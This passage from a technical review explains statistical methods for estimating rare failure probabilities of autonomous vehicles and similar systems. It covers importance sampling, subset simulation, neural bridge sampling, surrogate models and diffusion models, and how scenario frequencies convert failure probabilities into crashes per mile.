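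Seven of the eight cross-entropy estimates are lower than those from plain sampling. Most of the gaps are within the margin of error, and the eight comparisons aren't independent, because a run below one threshold is also below any higher one. But the gaps at 0.19 and 0.24 are about 2.5 standard errors, and a proposal that misses some failures would produce estimates that are too low. The learned proposal boxed in the test vehicle and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster. Its starting conditions also varied only half as much as those of the disturbance model, so it may have focused on one kind of danger and sampled others too little.

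### Norden and colleagues, 2019: a commercial driver-assistance system

A year later, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source highway driver-assistance system. Drivers had already driven more than 10 million miles with it, but nobody had published rigorous statistics on its safety.

The researchers connected it to the CARLA simulator and put it on a 1-kilometre stretch of highway with five other vehicles. The disturbances were the weather, the starting conditions and the behaviour of the other drivers. Each run lasted at most 10 seconds, and a time-to-collision under 0.1 seconds counted as a failure, whether or not the vehicles touched.

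They collected failures with a staged sampling method and trained a *normalizing flow* on those failures. A normalizing flow is a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one. It can serve as a proposal because it can calculate the density of anything it generates. They avoided the cross-entropy method because choosing a family of distributions and optimising over unstable weights are both difficult in high dimensions.

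The estimated failure probability was about 1 in 10,000 runs. At 20 metres per second a run covers 200 metres, so this is one failure in about 1,250 miles of this kind of traffic. For the most dangerous events, the flow produced about 1,000 times as many failures as plain sampling, and its estimate had about 100 times less variance. The comparison gave plain sampling the same total number of runs, including those used to collect the failures, so it is fairer than the comparison in the 2018 study. The reference value came from about 160,000 plain runs. At 1 failure in 10,000, that is about 16 failures, so the reference itself has a relative error of about 25%.

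Many of the failures happened when direct sunlight or heavy rain interfered with the camera. In one, the perception software correctly assigned a very high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planner did not respond cautiously and accelerated into the car. An engineer testing either part alone would have missed the problem.

The figure of 1,250 miles does not apply to OpenPilot cars on the road, because most of them have radar, which CARLA could not simulate, and a system that disengages when the driver looks away, which the test left out. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that radar might have prevented some of the crashes and that the estimate is biased if the traffic model is wrong. Sinha and O'Kelly later developed neural bridge sampling, another staged method.

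### Uesato and colleagues, 2018: learning from weaker versions

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the tester learns only whether a run failed, not how close it came to failing. The cross-entropy method then has little information for fitting a proposal. One of the paper's test systems, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, fell about once in 110,000 runs, so collecting enough falls to fit a proposal would take a huge number of runs.

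Instead, they learned from earlier versions of the same system, which had failed much more often during training and whose failures were already recorded. They trained a neural network on those failures to predict f(x), the chance that a run with starting conditions x would fail.

In their set-up, the tester controls only the starting conditions, and other randomness affects what happens afterwards. The ideal proposal then becomes proportional to √f(x) × p(x), so starting conditions that only sometimes lead to failure get a larger share of the runs than their share of the failures. When the starting conditions fully determine the outcome, f is always 0 or 1, so the square root changes nothing and the ideal proposal is the same as before.

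They tried this on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, whose failures were collisions with a wall:

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in runs needed to find one failure (median) | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Runs to estimate the failure probability, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure probability, learned proposal | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction in runs needed for the estimate | 14 times | 34 times |

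The estimates in this table only have to be within a factor of three of the true value, with 95% confidence. Even with this loose requirement, the gain in estimating risk was about 90 times smaller than the 3,100-fold gain in finding failures, because an estimate needs a representative sample of all failures, while a search needs only one failure of any kind.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their proposal covers all the important failures, since the variance would otherwise explode. The toy example shows that a sample can miss failures without showing any sign of high variance. But their claim is supported by a comparison of their estimates with 5 million plain runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. A tester with a slower simulator would not be able to make that comparison.

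The method depends on the final system failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. If training removed the old weaknesses and left a new one, the network would predict a low probability of failure for the cases that trigger it, and the proposal would seldom sample them. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as plain sampling alone. It protects against common failures that the network fails to predict, but not against rare ones.

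### Proposals that react to the situation

Later researchers extended importance sampling to whole traffic environments, while others worked on the proposal distributions. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) handles long runs by letting the proposal depend on the simulation's current state. At each step, a neural network takes in the state and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the next disturbance is drawn.

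A proposal that depends on the state can cover several kinds of failure with a simple distribution at each step. In one test, a controller tries to keep a pendulum upright, and the pendulum can fall to the left or the right. A proposal that always pushes in the same direction finds only one kind of fall, but a state-dependent proposal finds both because it can push the pendulum whichever way it is already leaning.

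The network learns from a set of runs that is updated repeatedly. In each update, every run gets a new candidate drawn from the current proposal, and the candidate replaces the old run with probability min(1, new weight/old weight). The network then learns to imitate the updated set. If only failures counted, nearly every early candidate would have a weight of zero and the set would never improve. A steep but smooth curve therefore replaces the sharp line between safe and failing runs, which gives near misses a small weight.

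They compared the methods on four problems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The percentages are the average size of the error relative to the failure probability:

| Test | Failures per 100,000 runs | Steps | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crosswalk | 5.9 | 100 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
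| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

For the pendulum, the cross-entropy method found falls in only one direction, and its estimates were about half the true value. The estimates from the ten trials were also close to each other, so repeating the experiment as a check would have made a tester more confident in the wrong answer.

The state-dependent proposals did best on all four problems, including the crosswalk, where a vehicle controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model encounters a pedestrian and the disturbances have 500 dimensions in total. The reference probabilities come from 10 million plain runs and are uncertain by 4% to 7%, so we can't tell how much of the pendulum's 6% error comes from the method. The network needs access to the simulation's state, which not every simulator provides. The proposal can also miss some kinds of failure, because it won't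 learn to produce a kind that no training run comes near.

Such an omission is less likely with a heavier-tailed proposal, whose density falls off more slowly far from its centre. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested this on a problem with three failure regions. With a light-tailed proposal, the search never found the third region and the estimate was clearly biased. A heavy-tailed proposal did significantly better and took fewer rounds.

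### An upper limit that allows for missed failures

Arief and colleagues wanted an estimate that could be too high but not too low. They assumed that making a disturbance more extreme never turns a crash into a safe run. Under this assumption, each safe run shows that milder disturbances are also safe, and their method counts every disturbance not yet shown to be safe as a failure.

In the toy example with two failure regions, suppose the most extreme safe errors found so far are 3.9 and −4.1. Everything between them must be safe. The remaining errors have a total probability of 6.9 in 100,000, which is a valid upper limit on the true failure probability of 4.5 in 100,000. If the tester had tried only positive errors, all the negative ones would still count as failures, and the limit would be just over 50%, which is useless but does not understate the risk.

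With many disturbances, the safe ranges become boxes and their combined boundary is very jagged. The method therefore trains a neural network to draw a smoother boundary and adjusts it until every point the network classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. It then finds the most likely point in each part of the predicted failure region and samples around all of these points at once. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, the shorter version of the work, gives the same guarantee that, with high confidence, the estimate is no more than a small fraction below the true failure probability. The number of runs needed grows only slowly as failures become rarer.

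In a two-dimensional test, a cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave an estimate about 50% too low while reporting a relative error below 5%. The new method gave valid upper and lower limits on the failure probability. For a ten-step random walk, the new method's upper limits were up to 2.5 times the true value. In the driving test, a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model followed a human driver who changed the throttle every 4 seconds for a minute. Plain sampling found no crashes in 10,000 runs. The cross-entropy method gave a lower estimate with one normal distribution than with 64, which suggests that the single-distribution version missed some of the crashes.

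The guarantee depends on the assumption about extreme disturbances. That assumption is plausible for a car ahead that brakes harder and harder, and plots of pairs of disturbances from the driving test were consistent with it. But it fails for the planner described earlier, which discards sensor readings that look impossible. Because a run with a large error was safe, the method would wrongly treat a moderate error that causes a crash as safe too, and the upper limit could be too low. Arief and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover such systems, and suggest transforming the disturbances into a form where the assumption holds.

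### A guarantee for a limited number of runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, make no assumption about the shape of the failure region. They mix the disturbance model into the proposal:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x)

Here s is a distribution that concentrates on suspected failures, and α is the share of runs that come from it. Since q(x) is never less than (1 − α) p(x), no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If α is one half, the largest possible weight is 2, compared with 59 billion in the toy example. The proposal can also produce any failure that plain sampling can.

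Bounded weights make it possible to calculate an upper limit that holds for any fixed number of runs N, without relying on a normal approximation. With confidence 1 − β,

P_fail ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. If s covers the failures well, V is small and the last term dominates. The limit then approaches the true value in proportion to 1/N, whereas with plain sampling the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

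For very rare failures, the last term stays large compared with the true probability unless the tester does many runs. In the toy example with both failure regions, α at one half and 95% confidence, 450 runs give a limit of at least 3.8%, about 850 times the true probability. Getting the limit down to twice the true value takes about 390,000 runs, even if s covers both regions. Plain sampling with an ordinary binomial limit would typically need about 130,000. The new method needs fewer runs only if the tester wants a tight limit. Getting within 10% of the true value takes about 4 million runs, compared with nearly 7 million for plain sampling.

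The published tests involve more frequent failures. In a braking scenario with a failure probability of 0.845%, the new limit converged faster than the one from plain sampling. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. The suspected failure region left out some of the quadrotor's failures, but the limit was still valid because the other part of the mixture could sample them.

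The guarantee requires independent runs and densities that the tester can calculate exactly. Dietrich and colleagues also choose s before drawing the runs for the estimate. If a tester kept adjusting s to the results of those runs, the stated confidence would no longer hold.

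## Estimates from staged sampling, surrogate models and diffusion models

Staged sampling reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It needs only a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the vehicles. Unlike importance sampling, it does not need a proposal whose density the tester can calculate, and it avoids the problem that weights can collapse over long runs.

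Suppose the tester sets a series of ever smaller gaps, the last of which is a collision, and writes F₁, F₂, …, F_K for the events that a run's smallest gap falls below each of them. A run that passes one threshold has also passed all the earlier ones, so

P_fail = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_K | F_K₋₁)

If each of five factors is 0.1, the failure probability is 1 in 100,000, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of 1 in 10. Structural engineers call the method *subset simulation*, the name used in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). *Multilevel splitting* is a closely related version.

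### Staged sampling, step by step

1. Draw N runs from the disturbance model and record the smallest gap in each.
2. Set the threshold so that the most dangerous 10% of runs pass it. Replace the rest with copies of the runs that passed.
3. Change the disturbances in each copy slightly and simulate it again. If the new run still passes the threshold, accept it with probability min(1, p(new)/p(old)). Otherwise keep the old run. Repeat this several times, so that the copies spread out and represent the disturbance model among runs past the threshold.
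4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the runs are failures, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

Step 3 is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which samples from a distribution by making many small random moves. In the toy example, the thresholds are errors of about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 32% of the runs with errors above 3.72 also have errors above 4, the point of collision. Multiplying 0.1⁴ by 0.32 gives the correct answer of 3.2 in 100,000.

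If all the runs were independent, the relative variances of the stages would add up. With N runs per stage, five stages with a probability of 0.1 each would have a total relative variance of 45/N. Reaching a relative error of 10% would then take 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 in total, compared with ten million for plain sampling. In practice, staged sampling needs more simulations than this, because the copies remain similar to each other and each one takes several simulations to spread out.

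Norden and colleagues used multilevel splitting to collect the OpenPilot failures on which they trained their normalizing flow. Even without the flow, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten for the rarest events, but plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. The failures fell into four visible clusters, one for each combination of sunlight or rain with low or high relative speed, so the method can find several kinds of failure in one search.

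### How a stage can lose a failure region

The early stages keep only runs that already look dangerous, so staged sampling can miss failures that begin abruptly. Suppose the toy vehicle that also collides when the error falls below −4.2 keeps a wide gap at all other negative errors, and the planner swerves suddenly at −4.2. With 4,500 runs in the first stage, there is a 94% chance that none has an error below −4.2. In that case, the runs that are kept will all have positive errors, and small moves can't take them across the safe errors to reach −4.2. The tester will report about 3.2 in 100,000 instead of the true 4.5.

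In most of the remaining 6% of cases, one such run appears by chance, and the estimate is more than five times too high. The method is still unbiased, as Norden and colleagues point out, because the many low estimates and the few high ones average out to the right answer, but a tester who runs it once will probably get a low estimate.

Breitung (2019), in *The geometry of limit state function graphs and subset simulation*, gives counterexamples of this general kind and argues that the method relies on unstated assumptions about the shape of the failure region. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method* advises analysts to use what they know about the system's physical behaviour to avoid such errors. It also warns that the standard way of making random moves becomes inefficient when there are many disturbances, though modified versions that change them one at a time overcome this. Kinnear and DiazDelaO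 (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, propose a branching version of the method for cases where the random moves fail to reach every part of the region.

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard thresholds with gradual ones. Write f(x) for the safety of a run and γ for the value at which it becomes a failure. At stage k, the density is

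ρ_k(x) = p(x) for a failing run, and p(x) × exp(−β_k (f(x) − γ)) for a safe one

When β is 0, this is the disturbance model. As β rises, safe runs lose density and failures make up a larger share of the distribution. A toy run with an error of 2 is two units short of failure, so it keeps 14% of its density when β is 1 and 0.25% when β is 3. Because the penalty changes gradually, the sampler can use the derivatives of f to move runs towards failure.

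Call the total area under the density at each stage Z_k. It starts at 1 and shrinks towards the failure probability. The estimate is the product of all the ratios Z_k/Z_k₋₁ and the share of runs in the last stage that fail. *Bridge sampling* estimates each ratio using runs from both of its stages:

Z_k/Z_k₋₁ = E_k₋₁[√(ρ_k/ρ_k₋₁)] / E_k[√(ρ_k₋₁/ρ_k)]

The subscript on each E is the stage that supplies the runs. The ratio is accurate if the two distributions overlap well. A normalizing flow increases the overlap by mapping the runs from every stage onto nearly the same bell curve, which takes only two extra simulations for each run at each stage.

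The researchers compared the method with plain sampling and multilevel splitting on six problems. Each method had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator runs depending on the problem. The percentages are typical errors relative to the failure probability over ten trials, calculated as the square roots of the published mean squared errors:

| Test | Failures per million runs | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
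|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy problem | 3.6 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car, driver 1 | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, driver 2 | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling was the most accurate on every problem. On the hill-climbing car problem, multilevel splitting did worse than plain sampling because the method's random moves poorly explored the failure region, which has a very irregular shape. The car's controller was formally proven to succeed from a standing start, but it sometimes failed when Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover.

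The racing cars show why an average score is a poor guide to rare failures. The two neural-network drivers had nearly equal average scores, 903 and 899, but the first had a catastrophically low score about 2.6 times as often. The errors for these two are less certain than the others. Each simulation took up to a minute, so the reference probabilities come from only 2 million plain runs, which would contain about 50 failures for the first driver and 19 for the second. The published racing errors therefore include only the variation between trials, and would not show whether the method had missed the same failures in every trial.

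The method also needs derivatives of the safety measure, which most driving simulators don't provide. For the racing cars, the researchers approximated the derivatives with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a function's values between known points and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

### A surrogate that predicts where the system fails

A Gaussian process can also stand in for the simulator in the probability calculation itself. Such a stand-in is a *surrogate model*. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and two engineers from the aviation company Xwing fitted one to a system that reports only whether each test passed or failed. For every possible input x, the surrogate gives a predicted probability of failure and an uncertainty. Each round uses it to choose three tests:

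- *Exploration* picks a likely input where the surrogate is most uncertain.
- *Boundary refinement* picks an input where the predicted probability of failure is close to one half, to locate the edge of a failure region.
- *Failure sampling* draws an input from the disturbance model, restricted to the region where the surrogate predicts failure.

The first two rules favour likely inputs at the start and gradually give less weight to likelihood, so later tests also cover unlikely inputs. After each round, the researchers simulate the three tests and refit the surrogate. At the end, they have a list of real failures, the most likely of those failures, and a failure probability. They calculate the probability on a fine grid by adding up the density p(x) at every point where the surrogate predicts failure and dividing by the total density of all points.

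Their main test system was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. The two inputs were the angle of the approach, with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles. They ran 999 tests in a flight simulator, 571 of which were failures, and estimated a failure probability of 0.58%. Plain sampling would have found about 6 failures in the same number of tests, and would have needed about 17,000 tests to reach a relative error of 10%.

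The estimate settled after just over 400 tests, but its accuracy could not be checked directly because there was no independent value to compare it with. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's error after 999 tests was below 1%. Xwing was using the work to supplement its case for certification by the Federal Aviation Administration.

The grid calculation counts the surrogate's predictions, so any region that the surrogate wrongly marks as safe adds nothing to the estimate. An experiment on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions shows how much this depends on the choice of tests. Each version had 90 tests:

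| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Exploration found the fewest failures but gave one of the best estimates, because it spread its tests over the whole space. The estimate from the version that found the most failures differed from the true probability by 22%.

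Spreading tests out works only when there are few inputs. The grid had 500 points per input, which makes 250,000 points for two inputs but would make more than 10¹⁶ for six. A better sampling scheme could replace the grid, but the surrogate would still have to be fitted across all six dimensions from a limited number of tests. The method therefore suits scenarios with a few parameters, such as the speed and distance of a car that cuts in, but not noise that changes at every step.

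### Working backwards from the crash

A run with many steps becomes much easier to handle if the future depends only on the current state. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, write v(s) for the probability of eventually failing from state s. It is 1 in a collision and 0 after a safe ending. For any other state,

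v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′)

where the sum covers every possible disturbance x, and s′ is the state that it leads to. *Dynamic programming* solves this equation backwards from the final states. Suppose a car in state B collides with probability 0.01 and is otherwise safe. One step earlier, in state A, another driver speeds up with probability 0.1, which leads to B, and any other action is harmless. Then v(B) is 0.01 and v(A) is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The calculation gives the failure probability directly, without sampling.

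It also gives the ideal proposal for importance sampling. If the tester draws each disturbance with probability p(x | s) v(s′)/v(s), every run fails and the failures occur in their true proportions. Under this proposal, the other driver speeds up from state A with probability 0.1 × 0.01/0.001 = 1.

The difficulty is the number of states. Corso and colleagues described each vehicle by 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off, or 900 states in all. A computer can handle the 810,000 joint states of two vehicles, but not the roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ of five. They therefore split a five-vehicle scene into four pairs, each with the test vehicle and one other driver, and solved each pair separately. A neural network then combined the four solutions, using weights that depend on the situation and a correction learned from simulations of the whole scene.

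They tested this on a left turn at a T-junction, where the other drivers occasionally braked, sped up or signalled wrongly. With two vehicles, the share of runs that failed rose from 0.8% under plain sampling to 16.7% under the new method. With five vehicles, it rose from 0.11% to 22.2%. In one collision, a driver signalled a turn but went straight on, and the test vehicle pulled out in front of it. With exact values of v, every run that could end in a collision would do so. The new method's rates must be lower than 100% because of approximation errors, starting positions where no collision was possible, or both.

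With five vehicles, the four other drivers had 2,401 possible combinations of actions at each step. Corso and colleagues reduced these to 28 by letting only one driver deviate at a time. This excludes every collision that requires two drivers to make a mistake at the same moment, and drawing more samples from the resulting proposal cannot recover them. Corso and colleagues left an accurate estimate of the failure probability to future work. Producing one would mostly involve weighting the runs, since the probability of each disturbance under the proposal is known.

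### Diffusion models that generate failures

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by reversing a process that gradually adds noise to data. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues trained one to generate whole sequences of disturbances that cause failure.

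Their model takes a requested level of danger as an input. It first trains on runs of the disturbance model. In each round, it generates disturbance sequences for levels between the current threshold and failure, and the simulator measures their actual danger. The threshold then moves so that the most dangerous 30% to 50% of the new runs pass it, and the model trains on all the runs so far that meet the training threshold.

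To check whether the generated failures resembled real ones, the researchers collected 1,000 true failures by plain sampling. They defined a neighbourhood around each one, extending to its fifth-nearest true failure. *Coverage* is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure, so it falls when the model misses a kind of failure. *Density* is the average number of neighbourhoods that each generated failure falls in, divided by five, so it drops when the model generates failures unlike the real ones.

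On a simulated lunar lander with 400 disturbance values, adaptive stress testing had a search failure rate of 91% but a coverage of 0.03, because it kept producing nearly the same failure. The diffusion model had a lower search failure rate, 67%, and a coverage of 0.88. On an F-16 autopilot with 1,200 disturbance values, the diffusion model's coverage was 0.98, compared with 0.34 for a cross-entropy method with two normal distributions. Each method had 100,000 simulator runs per problem.

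*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* applied the technique to a car crossing an intersection while another vehicle approached from one of four directions. The disturbances were errors in the other vehicle's position and velocity, 92 values in all. The table compares the diffusion model with plain sampling and a cross-entropy method:

| Other vehicle comes from | Failures per million plain runs | Diffusion: search failure rate | Diffusion: density | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: coverage |
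|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | no failures found |
| East | 92.5 | 1.6% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.9% | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The diffusion model found a wider range of failures than the cross-entropy method for vehicles from every direction. But for vehicles from the west, more than half of the true failures had no generated failure near them. Vehicles from the south have the highest search failure rate, although a collision is about 500 times less likely from that direction than from the north.

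The study used a separate model for each direction. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that with a single model, failures from the north were so much more frequent that they soon dominated the training data, and the model missed failures from the other directions.

### What a failure sampler needs to give a probability

A perfect failure sampler would produce only failures, in their true proportions, so counting them would not show how many safe runs occur for each failure. The tester therefore has to weight each failure by p(x)/q(x), as in importance sampling, and this weighting requires the sampler's density q(x).

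For a diffusion model, q(x) is difficult to calculate because many sequences of noise-removing steps can lead to the same result. A tester could train a normalizing flow, whose density is easy to calculate, on the generated failures, as Norden and colleagues did with the failures from splitting. Bridge sampling is another option.

Multiplying the shares from the training rounds would not give a valid estimate of the failure probability, even though the rounds resemble staged sampling. In staged sampling, the random moves make the runs at each stage follow the disturbance model's distribution, restricted to runs beyond the threshold. The diffusion model's runs follow the distribution it has learned so far, and the published training procedure does not reweight them.

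Density and coverage can't fill this gap either, because they barely change when the proportions are wrong. The toy vehicle with two failure regions has about 70% of its failures above 4 and 30% below −4.2. A sampler that split its failures equally between the two regions would have a density near 1 and a coverage of about 0.95, compared with a coverage of 0.97 for a perfect sampler. Measuring coverage also requires a large set of true failures. For the lunar lander, collecting them took 2 billion plain runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, and those runs had already given the failure probability, about 5.6 in 10 million. The driving study needed 707 million plain runs for the south alone. A tester can't measure coverage on a new system, where plain sampling would take too much computation.

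### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | Size of the problems tested | Simulator runs | Failures it is most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural bridge sampling | up to 100 disturbance values | 50,000 to 100,000 | those whose early stages look safe |
| Bayesian safety validation | 2 inputs | 999 | those far from any test |
| Scene decomposition | 2 to 5 vehicles, 900 states each | not comparable | those that need several drivers to err at once |
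| Diffusion models | up to 1,200 disturbance values | 50,000 to 100,000 for training | rare kinds that common ones outnumber |

For a scenario with two or three parameters, a surrogate is the obvious choice, since it needs about a hundredth as many runs as the sampling methods. For sensor noise over a whole drive, staged sampling is the most practical way to get a probability, because it handles many disturbances and doesn't need the density of a proposal distribution. Diffusion models can handle even more disturbances, but at present they are better suited to showing engineers a range of failures than to estimating a probability, and Warner and colleagues used one to show such a range for the truck planner.

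None of the four approaches can guarantee that it has found every failure region. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) still describe failure regions with several dominant parts as a prominent challenge. Researchers are also combining the approaches. For example, Gouda, Battisti and colleagues use a surrogate, subset simulation and importance sampling in a method for several failure regions.

A tester could run two methods and compare their estimates. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence when both methods can miss the same failures. Multilevel splitting, neural bridge sampling and the diffusion models all start from ordinary runs and use a measure of closeness to failure to guide the search, so all three could miss a crash if that measure gives no warning of it. Bayesian safety validation uses only pass-or-fail results and sets aside a third of its tests for exploration,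 which makes it a more independent check when the number of inputs is small enough.

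## From one scenario to crashes per mile

A failure probability applies to one kind of scenario. The upper limit of 0.15% for the truck planner, for example, holds only for one cut-in scenario. A regulator can't convert this limit into crashes per million miles without knowing how often other vehicles cut in. That frequency is part of the *operational scenario distribution*, which describes how often each kind of driving situation occurs where the vehicle will operate.

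Suppose we divide all driving into n scenario types. Write λ₁ for the number of times the first type occurs per mile and p₁ for the failure probability each time it does, and so on for the other types. Then

crashes per mile = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₙpₙ

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) uses the same sum but replaces each scenario type's frequency per mile with its share of all scenarios, which gives the probability of failure in a randomly selected scenario. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (De Gelder, Elrofai et al., 2021) counts occurrences per hour.

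For one scenario type we have a measured frequency. Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, report 6,316 cut-ins in more than 110,000 kilometres of highway driving in Europe. That is about one every 11 miles, or 92,000 per million miles. The other numbers in this example are invented:

| Scenario type | Occurrences per million miles | Failure probability | Crashes per million miles |
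|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 92,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.92 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.20 |
| An oncoming vehicle enters the lane | 1 | 1 in 20 | 0.05 |

The oncoming vehicle has the highest failure probability, 5,000 times that of a cut-in, but contributes the fewest crashes. Halving the failure probability for cut-ins would prevent more crashes than eliminating all crashes of the other two types. A simple average of the three probabilities, like the equal weighting of six scenarios in the Stanford study, would depend almost entirely on the oncoming vehicle.

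Frequent scenarios also need very low failure probabilities. To show that cut-ins cause less than one crash per million miles, a tester has to show that fewer than 1 in 92,000 of them end in a crash. By the rule of 3/n, this takes about 277,000 random cut-ins without a failure.

Counting crashes treats them all as equally bad. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) therefore multiply each term by the consequences of a crash, such as injury severity. If a head-on crash in the example were 20 times as likely to kill someone as a cut-in crash, the two types would cause about the same number of deaths.

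### Where the frequencies come from

The frequency of a common scenario type is fairly easy to measure. Op den Camp and colleagues found 2,195 cut-ins in about 35,000 kilometres in the Netherlands and 161 in 2,500 kilometres in Germany, or one every 16 kilometres in both countries. The frequency of the dangerous versions is much harder to measure. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) treats the frequency of the type and the distribution of concrete cases within it as separate inputs. If 1 cut-in in 1,000 is close and fast enough to be dangerous, the European dataset contains about six of them, so their frequency is uncertain by roughly 40%.

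Scenario types can also overlap. If the vehicle ahead brakes just as another cuts in, the same crash may count under both types. Op den Camp and colleagues therefore treat the sum over scenario types as an upper limit on the total risk, exact only if no types overlap. This limit holds only if the list of types covers everything the vehicle may encounter.

A more fundamental objection is that the frequencies depend on the vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues took theirs from recordings of experienced human drivers, but *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that an automated driving system affects its own exposure to a scenario type. For example, a car that leaves a wide gap ahead may invite more cut-ins, and one that brakes for no reason will create dangerous situations behind it. For a similar reason, Op den Camp and colleagues reject testing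 only situations known to be critical, since a situation that is routine for one system may be critical for another.

### Targeted tests, random tests and 5,000-year bugs

Software testers have long debated whether to draw test cases from the distribution expected in use or to choose cases that seem likely to expose faults. Zhao and colleagues apply this debate to self-driving vehicles. They cite E. Adams, who found in 1980 that more than 60% of the faults in large IBM software systems were "5,000-year bugs", which each caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a thousand such faults prevents only as many failures as repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

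A search for crashes may likewise produce a long list of faults that hardly matter in use. Adaptive stress testing partly avoids this by penalising improbable disturbances, but it doesn't account for how rare the scenario itself is. A likely crash in a scenario that almost never occurs can still be a 5,000-year bug, one that causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Even so, such a bug would cause about 20 failures a year in a fleet of 100,000 vehicles in constant use.

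Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing to compare the two approaches. A vehicle has a single fault, which causes a failure in a randomly selected scenario with probability q. If any of t tests exposes the fault, engineers repair it completely without introducing another. With random tests, the expected failure probability afterwards is

q(1 − q)ᵗ

With targeted tests, it is q multiplied by the chance that every test misses the fault. If each test of the first type exposes the fault with probability d₁ and the tester runs t₁ of them, that type contributes a factor of (1 − d₁) to the power t₁. The other types contribute similar factors.

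Suppose first that the fault is equally easy to expose in every scenario type, with probability d per test. Targeted testing is then better if d is greater than q. The more interesting case is a fault confined to one type, when the tester divides the tests equally among n types and either approach is equally likely to hit the fault once it tests the right type. Targeted testing then wins if that type makes up less than 1/n of real driving, because it gets more tests than it would by chance. Random testing wins if the type makes up more than 1/n. (The last sentence of Zhao and colleagues' example states the second result the wrong way round, but their inequalities lead to this one.)

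For example, take a budget of 10,000 tests and 20 scenario types, with 500 targeted tests for each type:

| | Fault at roundabouts | Fault in car-following |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all scenarios | 0.1% | 50% |
| Failures within the type | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures across all driving | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance that random tests find it | 10% | 99% |
| Chance that targeted tests find it | 99% | 39% |

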